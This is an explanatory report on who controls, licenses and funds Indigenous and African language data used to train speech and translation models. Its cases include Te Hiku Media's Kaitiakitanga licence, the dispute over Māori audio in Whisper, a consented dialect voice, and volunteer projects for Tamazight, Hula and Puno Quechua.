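Te Hiku could withhold a faulty model because the model was in its possession. Its control over the recordings depends partly on licences, which let other people use something on certain conditions, and on agreements that both sides sign. These documents show who can refuse a use, who can change the terms and who gets any money. They show much less about what happens in practice, since a community can have a formal right to veto uses and never hear about the ones it might have vetoed.

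### Data sovereignty and the CARE principles

Data sovereignty is a people's right to govern how data about or from them is collected, stored and used. In an older sense, which *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* quotes, the phrase means managing information according to the laws and customs of the country that holds it. Indigenous organisations apply the idea to peoples rather than states. They find support in Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which recognises a right to control traditional knowledge, oral traditions and literatures. The declaration is not a statute, however, so a speaker can't simply sue a company for ignoring it.

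The right to control the data belongs to a group, whereas privacy law mostly protects individuals. If an elder posts an interview about how her family got its land, she has consented to the use of her own voice, but her cousins may feel that the story was theirs too. The Māori data sovereignty network Te Mana Raraunga states in its 2018 principles (parts of which appear in the Open University's *Cultural Case Study*) that collective Māori rights prevail over individual rights in some contexts. The network also asks people to keep Māori data in New Zealand where possible, and leaves it to Māori to decide which data are restricted (*tapu*) and which are open (*noa*).

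The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published a more general set in 2019, known as the CARE principles:

- *Collective benefit.* Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
- *Authority to control.* They have the right to govern it.
- *Responsibility.* People who work with the data should show how their work supports self-determination and benefits the community.
- *Ethics.* Indigenous people's rights and well-being should come first at every stage, from collection to later reuse.

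CARE was a response to FAIR, an earlier set of principles for making research data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can satisfy both. For example, an archive might list a recording in its public catalogue, describe it fully, and tell readers which tribe to ask for a copy. But a company can endorse all four CARE principles without giving anything up, because they include no procedure for complaints and do not specify who speaks for a people. Licences and contracts have to fill in those details.

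### The terms of the Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku's licence is named after kaitiakitanga, the Māori principle of guardianship. The station regards itself as the guardian of its recordings, not their owner. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* explains that Te Hiku will not release Māori data openly, that it handles requests according to *tikanga* (Māori customs and protocols), and that any benefit from the data should return to its source.

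The licence has several versions because Te Hiku receives speech in different ways. Under Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, someone who uploads an interview for transcription remains its guardian and decides whether colleagues can see it. Te Hiku remains guardian of the transcription software, Kaituhi, and anyone who uses it to build Māori datasets or language models violates the licence.

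Rongo, the pronunciation app, keeps a learner's recordings on the phone unless the learner chooses to share them. If the learner shares them, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of the recordings, the scores and a record of the learner's progress. It may use them to improve its models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation.

Other developers must sign a legally binding agreement before they can send speech to Te Hiku's models through the Papa Reo API, which connects their software to the station's. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, lists the uses it prohibits: surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data, and anything else inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, developers remain guardians of whatever they submit and choose whether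 Te Hiku may use it for improvements.

Te Hiku justifies these terms by pointing to unequal resources. It recognises the value of public tools and data, but argues that most Indigenous people lack the means to use them. Opening everything would mainly help those who already have the computers and engineers.

These terms concentrate authority in one organisation. Te Hiku grants access, interprets the customs that govern access, and can rewrite the licence, which it describes as a work in progress. It can therefore close a loophole quickly, but a developer who has built a product on the API depends on its goodwill. The published terms include no price list, no formula for dividing income among speakers, the station and the five tribes, and no appeal process. A speaker who disliked a decision would have to take it up with the station or the tribes' trustees.

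Case-by-case permission also takes staff time. In October 2023, Te Hiku Media said in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* that its team was too small to respond to every request and would put Indigenous communities and their supporters first.

Te Hiku holds the copyright on the wording of the licence, and nobody else may adopt it without approval. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* explains that a New Zealand government digital lab got permission and made it the default for Māori cultural content. Staff write the licence into the image, report or video itself, so that the conditions are harder to lose when somebody copies the file.

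### One company, six sets of terms

Suppose a Californian company wants to train a speech recogniser on a community's recordings and sell it. The answers below assume the company follows the rules.

| Arrangement | May it train the model? | Whom must it ask? | Who is paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaitiakitanga licence | Only with permission, which it probably won't get | Te Hiku | No set price; benefits should return to the source |
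| Masakhane-style open release (CC BY) | Yes, if it gives credit | Nobody | Nobody |
| Puno Quechua speech (CC0) | Yes, even without credit | Nobody | Nobody |
| Mozilla Data Collective | It depends on the dataset | Whoever provided the dataset, if the terms require it | The provider, if it charges |
| Nwulite Obodo licence | Yes, if it meets the conditions for its tier | The dataset's holder, where those conditions need agreement | The local community is meant to benefit |
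| Esethu framework | Yes, on commercial terms | The dataset's steward | The money is meant to support more data work |

Te Hiku would be the hardest for the company to deal with. The Papa Reo team has argued that only Māori should sell Māori language as a service. The company would not be allowed to collect Māori podcasts itself and transcribe them with Kaituhi, because the Kaituhi terms specifically list that use as a violation.

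Masakhane has no single licence for its members' work. It publishes datasets and models for anyone to download, although some datasets allow only non-commercial use. Under CC BY, a standard Creative Commons licence, a company can copy, change and sell the material as long as it credits the source. Birhane and colleagues worried about this outcome when they wrote about co-optation. Under a non-commercial licence, a company would have to negotiate with whoever holds the rights, which for a volunteer project could mean dozens of people.

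An open licence on a dataset does not always cover everything in it. GigaSpeech, a large collection of English speech, came out under a permissive software licence but includes YouTube videos with restrictive terms. The same problem affects projects that start from local newspapers or Bible recordings, because speakers who add transcripts or translations cannot grant rights that belong to a publisher.

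CC0 is the most permissive choice, since contributors give up their copyright as far as the law allows. The volunteers who recorded Puno Quechua, a variety spoken in southern Peru, released their speech under CC0, so a company can use it without telling anyone. The speakers exercised authority over their data by deciding to give it away, but they could do so only once. If they dislike what a company does with the recordings in 2030, they cannot revoke the release.

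The Mozilla Data Collective, which opened in 2025, is a platform where those who provide a dataset choose its terms. A company might find one collection free and another available only by agreement. The provider might be a speakers' association, or a university that recorded people years ago and no longer has any contact with them.

The Nwulite Obodo licence has different terms for different users, depending partly on where they are. A student in Kisumu can get easier terms than a Californian company, which should give something back to the people the data came from. CIPIT, a Kenyan law centre that helped draft the licence, criticises standard open licences in *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* for treating all users of African datasets alike. The idea grew out of long discussions with African NLP researchers, funders and legal scholars, according to *It's the NOODL License* (2025). CIPIT's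 *NOODL* reports that Maseno University in Kenya used the licence in 2025 for datasets in Dholuo, the Luo language.

A licence that sets stricter terms for users in rich countries relies on location as a rough guide to wealth. A rich company could avoid those terms by opening a subsidiary in Nairobi, while a Luo doctoral student in London with little money may face them. A licence can list exceptions, but each one makes it longer and harder for a volunteer to apply. Some open licences also forbid added restrictions, so a developer can't legally publish a dataset that combines data under such a licence with data that has extra conditions for rich countries.

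Most writing about this licence comes from people involved in it. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, introduced it to legal scholars as a remedy for unequal access. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL*, calls it an experiment with promise and limits. That report is more detached, but Mozilla's foundation commissioned it, and Mozilla has its own data platform to promote. Better evidence would be a signed agreement with a foreign company and a record of what the community received.

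The Esethu framework, published in 2025 with a collection of isiXhosa recordings, is also meant to bring money back, by using income from a dataset to pay for more data. The collection could then grow without a new grant each time, and nobody would have to divide a fee among millions of isiXhosa speakers, which would be impractical. How much speakers benefit depends on whether they need more data, and some might reasonably prefer to see the money spent on something else, such as a new library.

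### OpenAI's Whisper and the 1,381 hours

On 21 September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser for dozens of languages, trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. The Papa Reo team published its objection within months, and a research network reposted the opening under the title *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). The team was at first excited by the chance to fine-tune Whisper into a bilingual Māori and English model, but then asked how Whisper had learned Māori.

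The team put Whisper's training data at 1,381 hours for Māori and 338 for Hawaiian. *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Willison, 2023) links to the team's post and highlights its main questions: where the developers got the data, who let them have it, and who gave them the right to build something from it and release the result.

In passages of the post that the Open University uses for teaching, the team also argues that non-Indigenous people and companies will gain more from models such as Whisper than Indigenous communities will. It warns that governments could adapt Whisper to monitor Indigenous groups. It wants Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori, and Hawaiians to decide whether their language belongs on Duolingo. In the New Straits Times' *AI sparks concern about data sovereignty indigenous peoples* (2023), Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori ethicist, compared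 data to land and natural resources.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains that OpenAI collected audio that already had transcripts on the internet, then used software to remove bad transcripts. It does not name the websites that the Māori speech came from. So the team was right that the data came from the web, but it is still not known which recordings OpenAI used, whether the people who posted them had any right to do so, or whether Te Hiku's own broadcasts were among them.

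The figure of 1,381 hours may be wrong, because OpenAI sorted the audio with an automatic language detector. If the detector classified a recording as a language other than English and the transcript was in English, the recording went into the training data for translation from that language. The Welsh translation data supposedly came to 9,000 hours, more than for French or Spanish, but Radford and colleagues found that most of it was English speech with English captions that the detector had misclassified as Welsh. English recordings could have entered the Māori total in the same way, and only someone with the dataset can find out how many did.

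A lower number would weaken the claim about scale, but not the objection about consent, which would still apply to fifty hours of an elder's stories taken without permission.

In *Māori language governance & removal*, a thread on one of Whisper's Hugging Face pages, mmitchell asked for discussions with Māori and for a new version trained without their language. Sanchit Gandhi replied that OpenAI had scraped the data from the web and kept it private, so only OpenAI could retrain the model. Because Whisper chooses a language before it writes a transcript, he suggested that users could set the probability of choosing Māori to zero. This stops the output only in copies where the user changes the setting, and it doesn't remove anything the model has learned.

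Mahelona joined the discussion to say that his group wanted to know what OpenAI's data was, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it, but did not want the data itself. The group, whose own licence was restrictive, was asking for disclosure from a company that had released its model and code openly but kept its data sources secret.

### The Waikato-Maniapoto voice

Te Taka Keegan had the speaker's consent but faced a different problem. He and Kingsley Eng, then a master's student at the University of Waikato, built a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect from 7 hours and 45 minutes of recordings of Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and educator. IEEE Spectrum reported on the work in May 2026, in an article that Telkom University reposted.

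A panel of 68 fluent speakers, some of them Katipa's relatives, could tell the voice from hers only 65% of the time, when guessing would have given about 50%. One listener told 1News (*What is real?*, 2025) that the voice was like one she would hear at home. The likeness is good for learners who want to hear the dialect, but it also lets anyone with the model make Katipa appear to say things she never said.

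Keegan explains that the voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property rules, but to a collective from a Māori perspective. In that view, her ancestors handed it down and her role is to protect it for her grandchildren. He therefore withheld the model while he discussed guardianship with her three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa. The talks were still going on in May 2026.

Keegan could keep these choices open partly because nobody else had a claim on the model. Google gave a grant that allowed the team to pay Katipa fairly, but it set no conditions and took no ownership. The software, Piper, is open source and can run offline, so a tribe could keep the voice on its own computer. Catalyst IT, a New Zealand company, donated web hosting and computing power for a year, after which the guardians will need either another donor or a budget.

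The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (September 2025) announced that the voice would soon be ready for use, and Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI* (2026) reported that the team wanted young people to hear technology speak in a familiar way. The longer the discussion delays the release, the longer young people go without that voice. However, if the tribes wait too long, they can still release the voice later, whereas nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

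It is also unclear what happens if the three tribes disagree. One might want the voice used in schools, another might license it to a navigation company, and Katipa might object to both. A guardianship agreement would need to specify who can veto a use and what happens to the voice after Katipa's death.

### The case for openness and the case for control

People who favour open data can point to Masakhane's first year, when newcomers trained models on their own languages because they could download a corpus without contacting anyone. A student in Dakar has little chance of negotiating access with a foreign archive, especially one with only two employees to answer requests.

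Open data also lets outsiders check a dataset. Speakers were able to find German in a supposed Oshikwanyama corpus because they could open the file. Sharing data can also improve general models, which tend to work better in languages for which they have more data. Comparing languages in one test, Radford and colleagues found that the word error rate halved with each 16-fold increase in transcribed training speech. If that relationship held for a single language, a community that raised the available speech from 10 hours to 160 might cut a 60% error rate to about 30%. The pattern comes from one 2022 model and does not predict the result for any particular language, but it suggests that withholding data can leave a language with less accurate speech recognition.

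The argument for control starts with bargaining power. A company that needs recordings has to negotiate with whoever holds them, and the holder can ask for money, a change in the design or a promise about surveillance. Once the recordings are openly released, the company has no reason to negotiate. For a small language, the archive may be the only thing its speakers have that a technology company wants.

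Some recordings should not circulate, however useful they might be to others. Kukutai gives the example of genealogies (*whakapapa*), which many Māori regard as sacred. It would make no sense to judge a family's decision to keep its genealogy private by how much reuse is lost.

Te Hiku itself recognises a danger in controlling data. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* warns that people who fear exploitation may lock knowledge away from their own relatives as well, which stops it from passing to the next generation. It proposes letting people use the data in appropriate ways rather than keeping it like a relic in a museum.

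The remaining bargaining power depends on what data companies already have. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity can all write the standard form of te reo Māori taught in schools, and they learned it without Te Hiku's permission, so restricting more standard text would probably achieve little. But recordings of native speakers from Waikato or the Far North are still scarce, so tribes can still set conditions for their use. Keegan considers the Māori of existing AI tools "colonised" and hopes that tribes will eventually own language models for each dialect.

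Neither side needs to treat all materials alike. Te Hiku built its first recogniser on Mozilla's open software, and Keegan used open tools that included a draft set of Māori pronunciation rules. Sharing code doesn't expose the speakers. A community could publish its code, a description of its recordings and perhaps a small test set, while keeping the interviews under agreement. Outsiders could then scrutinise much of the work, though they couldn't reuse all of it. Te Hiku's insistence that people ask first makes most sense for the interviews, and least sense for ordinary sentences that volunteers recorded to help other people build tools.

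### Can anyone enforce a restriction?

A signed contract is the easiest restriction to enforce. If a developer uses the Papa Reo API to build a Māori corpus, Te Hiku has an agreement with that developer and can stop providing the service. But the developer's customers have not signed anything, so if one of them copies the transcripts and passes them to a third company, the contract binds neither the customer nor that company.

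Copyright applies even to people who never agreed to a licence, and there is a precedent for using it to enforce a licence that brings in no money. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a dispute over model railway software, a US appeals court held in 2008 that breaking the conditions of a free, open-source licence could be copyright infringement. To rely on this argument, a community would need to own the rights in its recordings and to have written its terms as conditions of the permission. Vague terms would be harder to enforce. A judge can tell whether somebody built a dataset, but would struggle to decide whether a use was inconsistent with tikanga, at least without expert evidence.

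Licences also cannot restrict uses for which copyright law requires no permission, as the standard Creative Commons text states. Japan and the European Union have exceptions that allow some copying for machine learning. Copyright also protects particular recordings and texts, not a language, so the Californian company is free to hire Māori speakers and record them itself.

The community then has to discover the breach, which can be difficult. Te Hiku, for example, could see that Whisper had learned Māori but not whose speech it had learned from. A speaker who finds her interview in a published dataset has evidence, but if she suspects it went into a private one, she would probably have to sue to find out. Even if she won, the company might pay damages and keep the model, since removing a recording's influence can require retraining.

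No court appears to have enforced the Kaitiakitanga, Nwulite Obodo or Esethu licence against a company that trained a model. This is weak evidence about what a court would decide, because the licences are new and have few users, and most contract disputes end privately. But the strong promises some people make for these licences are untested. The Whisper case did not test Te Hiku's licence, because nobody has shown that OpenAI used recordings covered by it.

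New Zealand law offers little extra help. Kukutai notes that the country has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. The New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* calls for the government to treat Māori data sovereignty as a foundation of national policy, but a tribe cannot enforce that recommendation in court.

Communities have therefore looked for protections outside the law. One is the Traditional Knowledge label, a digital tag that a community uses to tell people how it expects its material to be used. The Passamaquoddy people of north-eastern North America have attached such labels to wax cylinder recordings from 1890 in the US Library of Congress. The labels have no legal force, so they work only if people choose to follow them. But many librarians and researchers want to act responsibly and would otherwise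 not know whom to ask.

Āhau, a Māori technology company, uses engineering to protect data. Families record genealogies in its app, which encrypts the information on their own devices or on a computer that belongs to their kin group. The company keeps no copy on its own servers. Scrapers can't collect information that was never on a public page, however a California court rules on copyright. Anyone with a box of tapes can take the same precaution, and it costs much less than a lawsuit. It doesn't protect the broadcasts and interviews that communities put online years ago so that their relatives could hear them.

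## Project records: who contributes and who pays

Many language projects rely on speakers to make translations and recordings in their spare time. Three recent projects have published how many people contributed, and two of them also published how many signed up.

Awal is a website where speakers of Tamazight, also called Berber, translate sentences and check each other's work. Three non-profit organisations in Catalonia launched it in 2024, although most of the language's 40 million or more speakers live in North Africa (Öktem and Boudichat, *Awal*, 2025). Alp Öktem also co-authored Masakhane's 2020 paper. On Vavanagi, the website of the Hula project in Papua New Guinea, people translate English sentences into Hula. Olewale and colleagues placed the project at the top of their own five-level scale. In Peru, Huaman, Gamarra Lafuente and colleagues ran a two-month campaign to collect speech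 (*Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua*, 2026).

| | Awal | Vavanagi | Puno Quechua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers of the language | Over 40 million | About 10,000 | About 465,000 |
| Period | January 2024 to June 2025 | Not given | January to February 2026 |
| Registered | 286 | Not given | 396 |
| Contributed | 66 | 77 translators and 4 reviewers | 151 |
| Contributors as a share of those registered | 23% | Unknown | 38% |
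| Output | 6,421 translations, 3 hours of speech | 12,124 sentence pairs | Not given separately for the campaign |
| Average per contributor | 97 translations | 157 sentence pairs per translator | Unknown |
| Reward | Points | 0.10 kina a sentence | Vouchers and certificates |

The average of 97 for Awal is the total divided by the number of contributors. Öktem and Boudichat give 86, which would require about 75 contributors, and do not explain the difference.

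In Peru, the organisers confirmed 292 of the 396 people who registered, and 52% of those confirmed contributed. Only 31 people completed the whole campaign, 21% of the contributors and 8% of those who registered. Masakhane had a similar drop-off in 2020, when 33 of its roughly 400 participants contributed benchmarks.

The Hula project had by far the largest share of its language's speakers working as translators, about one in 130. The share was one in 3,100 for Puno Quechua. For Awal it was one in 600,000, or one in 1,500 counting only the 100,000 speakers in Catalonia. A village project has an advantage here because word of it can reach everybody.

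### "Don't write correctly"

Awal got fewer contributions than its organisers had expected, so they interviewed promoters and contributors to find out why. The main reason was that fluent speakers did not trust their own writing. At workshops, people often said they "don't write correctly" or did not know the standard form. Some of them regularly write to their families in Tamazight, using Latin letters, but considered this too informal for a public dataset.

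Competing scripts made the problem worse. Morocco chose Tifinagh, an alphabet based on a traditional Berber script, as the official script in 2003, but most people never had a chance to learn it. Awal accepts both Tifinagh and Latin letters, and 62% of its translations are in Latin. This lets more people take part, but it splits the translations into two small collections unless developers convert one script into the other.

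Awal also let users label their dialect, but the labels satisfied hardly anyone. They covered a standard form, three Moroccan dialects and "Other", so a Kabyle speaker from Algeria had to choose "Other". Many speakers in the diaspora did not know Standard Moroccan Tamazight. Academics advised the team to drop the labels because they considered the written language already unified.

Öktem and Boudichat also treat mixed language as a data quality problem. Speakers in Morocco mix in Moroccan Arabic, and those abroad borrow from the languages around them. Elderly women in the diaspora kept more of the older dialect forms, but they are probably not the most likely to type translations into a website. The Hula reviewers found the same kind of mixing, such as *ketolo* for "kettle", borrowed from Tok Pisin, Papua New Guinea's main common language. They described it as a sign of how young people in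 the village now talk. Accepting borrowed words gives unsure speakers one less reason to stay away from a project, though a dictionary-maker might prefer the older word.

Most of Awal's data came from academics, linguists and activists. The team now plans to concentrate on these contributors while helping other speakers gain confidence in writing. This would probably produce more sentences, but a translation system trained on those sentences would learn the Tamazight of people with linguistic training.

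### A WhatsApp group and a prize pool

The Hula project began in a WhatsApp community that has groups for canoe racing, church, history and language. Members of the language group were discussing a Bible translation that had been going on for years, and asked whether AI could speed it up. One of them, who had a technical background but not in web development, built the site with AI coding tools.

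The language group's administrators became the reviewers and its members the translators, so the project did not have to recruit strangers, and translators already knew who would read their sentences. Elders lead the review. When a reviewer sees a problem, they leave a comment and the translator or another reviewer submits a better version. Reviewers approved 91% of sentences on the first attempt.

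The two validation figures should not be compared, although Awal's looks much worse at 34%. An Awal translation needs approval from two other users, so the remaining 66% includes sentences that nobody had checked yet. Four reviewers with a recognised role may be more reliable than users who are invited to check each other's work.

The Hula translators also get paid, currently 0.10 kina (two to three US cents) a sentence. The money comes from Hula speakers in towns, who give between 10 and 100 kina each. They often use the language less but have more money to spare. At the current rate per sentence, the whole collection would have cost about 1,212 kina, an average of 16 kina per translator and slightly more than twelve donations of 100 kina.

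Sixteen kina is not much for a whole project, but the sentences are short, with a median length of eight words. Someone who translated one sentence a minute would earn six kina an hour, which might matter in a village where people have little cash. Paying by the sentence also rewards speed, so the project needs its reviewers. Awal awards points for every character typed in both the original and the translation, which gives people a reason to choose long sentences.

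Olewale and colleagues put the total technical cost at under US$20, which covers things like the database and the web address but not the prize pool, the translators' phones or the unpaid time of the person who built the site. An Australian research grant supported the academic side. The project shows that a community can collect text very cheaply, but it has not yet trained a translation model, so it does not show that a community can build and run a translator for US$20.

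### Speaking instead of writing

Puno Quechua speakers have the same difficulty with writing as Tamazight speakers. Their schools teach almost entirely in Spanish, and Huaman and colleagues describe most speakers as illiterate in their own language. Yet 38% of those who registered contributed, compared with 23% for Awal.

One possible explanation is that volunteers could choose between reading, speaking, listening and writing. Someone who would never type a sentence in Quechua could talk about farming or healthcare, two of the subjects the organisers had prepared. Awal also collected speech, but on a separate website where people had to read prepared sentences aloud. The Peruvian campaign also offered vouchers and partnered with a regional university and a community group, Illariy Ch'aska. Awal's team tried several times to work with Morocco's royal institute for the language but never got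 a reply.

When contributors speak instead of writing, somebody still has to transcribe the recordings. By the end of the campaign, the Puno Quechua collection had 35.3 hours of spontaneous speech, of which volunteers had transcribed and checked only 14.7%. (The collection includes earlier recordings, so its hours can't be meaningfully averaged over the 151 contributors.) The Hula team hopes to split the work between elders, who know the language best and would record their translations, and younger people, who are more used to typing and would transcribe them. The team has not tried this yet.

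### Which factor mattered?

The Hula project had an existing group, elders as reviewers, payment, short sentences and a small community. Awal had none of these, though it did have some events and a core of willing activists. Because the Hula project had both money and trust, comparing the two projects cannot show which made the difference. If each of the five factors can be present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and three projects can cover at most three of them.

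The Peruvian campaign shows that low literacy does not have to keep turnout as low as Awal's. The gap of 15 percentage points between the two projects is larger than chance would normally produce with several hundred people in each. But the projects differed in their tasks, rewards, partners and length, any of which could explain the gap.

The turnout figures measure slightly different things. Somebody may register on a website out of curiosity after hearing a talk, whereas a volunteer for a two-month campaign probably has a clearer idea of what it involves. The Hula project had 77 translators, but its turnout cannot be calculated because Olewale and colleagues do not say how many people belong to the language group.

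Comparisons within one project are more useful, because the language and its spelling stay the same. Awal opened with a weekend "datathon" in February 2024, at which people in Barcelona and online translated more than 3,500 sentences. If those all went into the project's total, one weekend produced over half of it. Contributors added fewer than 3,000 more over the following 16 months, or about 180 a month. People were presumably no more confident about their spelling that weekend than afterwards, so the event probably made a large difference. Some of the keenest volunteers may also have contributed all they meant to during the launch.

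The Hula translators sped up instead, finishing the first 2,000 sentences in two weeks (about 143 a day) and the next 1,500 in three days (500 a day). Practice, more translators or the prize money could explain the change, but the published figures do not separate these effects.

Small experiments would cost very little and would reveal more about how payment and the choice between typing and speaking affect contributions than another uncontrolled project would. Awal has 220 registered users who have never contributed. The team could invite a random half of them to type a translation and the other half to speak one, then count how many in each half respond. The Hula project could vary the payment at random between batches of sentences.

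### Papa Reo's grant and what comes after it

Building and maintaining a speech recogniser takes full-time staff and powerful computers, which a prize pool cannot pay for. Te Hiku Media got funding for these from the New Zealand government. RNZ's *Digital platform to ease access of te reo Māori* (2019) reported an award of NZ$13 million over seven years to Te Hiku and Dragonfly Data Science for Papa Reo, one of four programmes sharing NZ$49 million. The other three concerned fish and shellfish farming, environmental data and methods for scientific research. Papa Reo was the only successful project from outside a university, according to RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024).

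The government chose data science as the general field and offered each programme between NZ$1 million and NZ$3 million a year. Computerworld's *Government to give data science a $49m boost* reported that each programme had to start from a real-world use, which applicants could propose. Te Hiku proposed language tools, first for te reo Māori and New Zealand English and later for Samoan and Hawaiian. In a statement published in *Data Science platform* by MBIE, the ministry responsible for research funding, Te Hiku looks forward to people mixing Māori, Samoan and English in a single request to their phones.

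The priority also predated the funding. In Waatea News' *Papa Reo digital vision wins science fund backing* (2019), Peter-Lucas Jones said the project grew out of the station's 2013 meeting with native speakers, all over 75. The elders did not ask for a neural network; Jones and Keoni Mahelona worked out what the technology could do. An earlier government grant, meant to build scientific skills in Māori organisations, had helped bring Mahelona to the station.

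In its second year, Papa Reo used grant money to install a server in Kaitaia that Te Hiku calls one of the fastest AI machines in the country. After the grant ends, the engineers can keep training models on it without renting computers from a foreign company, although they will still need funding for salaries.

The programme's seven years of funding, which began in 2020, end in 2027, and the rules have changed since Te Hiku applied. MBIE's *A new funding strategy for the science system*, last updated in May 2026, promises that existing contracts will continue unchanged. A new body, Research Funding New Zealand, decides whether to reinvest in programmes like this one, under a strategy that favours economic growth and research with commercial results.

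RNZ (2025) reported that the fund behind Papa Reo had also lost NZ$37.5 million, which the government took from contracts that were coming to an end. Scoop's *Govt Kept Secret Cuts To Science Funding* adds that the money went to a new Institute for Advanced Technology. Papa Reo's contract ends within the period concerned, but this does not show that its money was part of the transfer. Tech New Zealand's *Five AI Research Concepts Selected for National Platform Funding* (2025) reported that the institute is backing a national AI research platform with up to NZ$70 million over seven years and had shortlisted five proposals by December 2025. Its stated aims include faster commercialisation and the growth of high-tech businesses.

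Te Hiku would find it hard to satisfy a funder that mainly wants sales. When RNZ gave the station access to old broadcasts for training its models, one condition was that nobody should make money from that access. If Te Hiku sold a transcription service trained on those recordings, it would at least have to explain why this was allowed. The condition protects the families of people on the tapes, but it also limits how Te Hiku could replace the grant.

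The station has other income. MBIE awarded it a research grant in 2023 for tools to help people use Māori and English sources on climate resilience. Te Māngai Pāho offers up to NZ$850,000 for its regional news. But broadcasting money is insecure too. The Spinoff reported that the national Māori radio network, which Jones chairs, had considered going to court over a possible loss of station funding.

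### From free computing to foundation grants

Masakhane's members started with unpaid work and free computers. The Masakhane African Languages Hub has since attracted money from Google.org, the Gates Foundation, the British foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre. Its 2025 pilot drew 93 applications from 22 countries, according to HapaKenya. The 2026 LINGUA Africa call drew more than 800.

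The size of the grants in that call gives a good idea of what the funders wanted most. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* suggests these upper limits:

| Type of project | Cash (US$) | Computing credits (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| Data, such as recordings or translations | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Models and tools | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Applications in a particular sector | 250,000 | 400,000 |

A team that wanted to deploy a farming assistant could therefore ask for five times as much cash as one that wanted to record speakers. The difference is partly justified, since running a service costs more than collecting sentences, but many languages still lack the data such a service would need.

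The computing credits are for Microsoft's and Google's own cloud services, so winners cannot use them to pay a translator or buy a server. The Masakhane African Languages Hub announced that some winners would receive both cash and credits, and others only credits. A credits-only award is useful to an engineer with a finished dataset but does little for a group whose main expense is paying speakers. The total is also modest, at more than $1 million (Aimuengheuwa, 2026, *Microsoft, Partners Launch $1 Million+ 'LINGUA Africa Open Call' Initiative*), or roughly $40,000 a project if the final total was close to that.

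### The 26 projects

Bwire (2026), in *Africa’s AI Push Targets Languages Spoken by 500 Million People*, describes many of the projects that won in August 2026. Most of them concern health or farming:

- The World Health Organization will build health resources in ten languages, from Kiswahili and Hausa to Cape Verdean and Bissau-Guinean-style *Crioulo*.
- Makerere University in Uganda will record speech about the health of mothers and children in five languages, including Acholi and Dinka.
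- The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, in Abu Dhabi, will build a farming adviser that uses pictures as well as text, in ten languages.
- AntuGrow, a Kenyan company, will offer farming advice and lessons about credit by voice in six languages.
- Ushahidi, a Kenyan technology organisation, will make health and education resources in Tonga, Tjwao and Doma.

The applicants chose the languages, but the funders had already named the areas they would favour: farming and food, education, health, financial services and government services. The funders introduced the list with "such as", so other subjects were possible, but an applicant competing with 800 others had a strong reason to choose one from the list.

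Large languages did well, with Kiswahili in at least four of the projects and Luganda in at least three. The funders also deserve credit for including some very small languages, such as Tjwao and Doma, which offer little prospect of a market. But those two languages are from Zimbabwe, and Ushahidi, which runs the project that covers them, is based in Kenya. Whether Ushahidi is building with their speakers depends on what the speakers can refuse or change, and the list of winners does not include that information.

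The call also required winners to release openly licensed resources. A community that wanted terms like Te Hiku's would have had to give up those terms or look for money elsewhere. The funders have a reasonable case, since open data lets others build on the work they fund, but they decided an important question about control before any speakers had applied.

### Companies that sell language tools

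Jade Abbott, one of Masakhane's founders, also co-founded Lelapa AI, a South African company that sells language tools under the name Vulavula. Whitehead (2026) reported in *Lelapa AI Adds Voice Generation and Looks Beyond Africa* that the company was adding synthetic speech and preparing to enter markets outside Africa.

A company like this can pay regular salaries and add a language without waiting for a funder's next call. But it has to find a customer to pay for each language. Speakers of a small language rarely have the money, so the customer is more likely to be a bank, an employer or a government, and that customer will decide what the technology is used for. A bank might pay for a system that answers customers in isiZulu but have no interest in one that transcribes family stories.

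Expansion abroad also weakens such a company's claim to build with speakers. African founders can speak from experience about some African languages, but in Peru they would be foreigners, and Quechua speakers would have as much reason to ask for a veto as they would with a company from California.

### Do funders' priorities replace speakers' priorities?

| Project | Who pays | Who chose the language | Who chose the use |
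|---|---|---|---|
| Awal | The Catalan development agency and the city of Barcelona | Organisations in Catalonia | The same organisations |
| Vavanagi | Hula speakers in towns, with an Australian grant for research | Hula speakers | Hula speakers, starting with the Bible |
| Puno Quechua | British, Austrian and French sources and a Stanford programme | Researchers, with local partners | Researchers, after assessing local needs |
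| Papa Reo | The New Zealand government | Te Hiku | Te Hiku, following the elders' mission |
| Masakhane in 2020 | Unpaid members | Whoever trained the model | The founders, who chose translation |
| LINGUA Africa | Microsoft, Google.org and the Gates Foundation, with the Hub | Applicants | Applicants, mostly within sectors the funders preferred |

The Hula project is a good test of the complaint about funders because its speakers began with Bible translation, which would fit none of the preferred sectors in the LINGUA Africa call. The songs and recipes that Nekoto and Gowases wrote down in Namibia would not have fitted easily either. In both cases, speakers chose the material without being given a list. Plenty of speakers may well rank health and farming above a hymn or a recipe, but the call was not designed to show whether they do.

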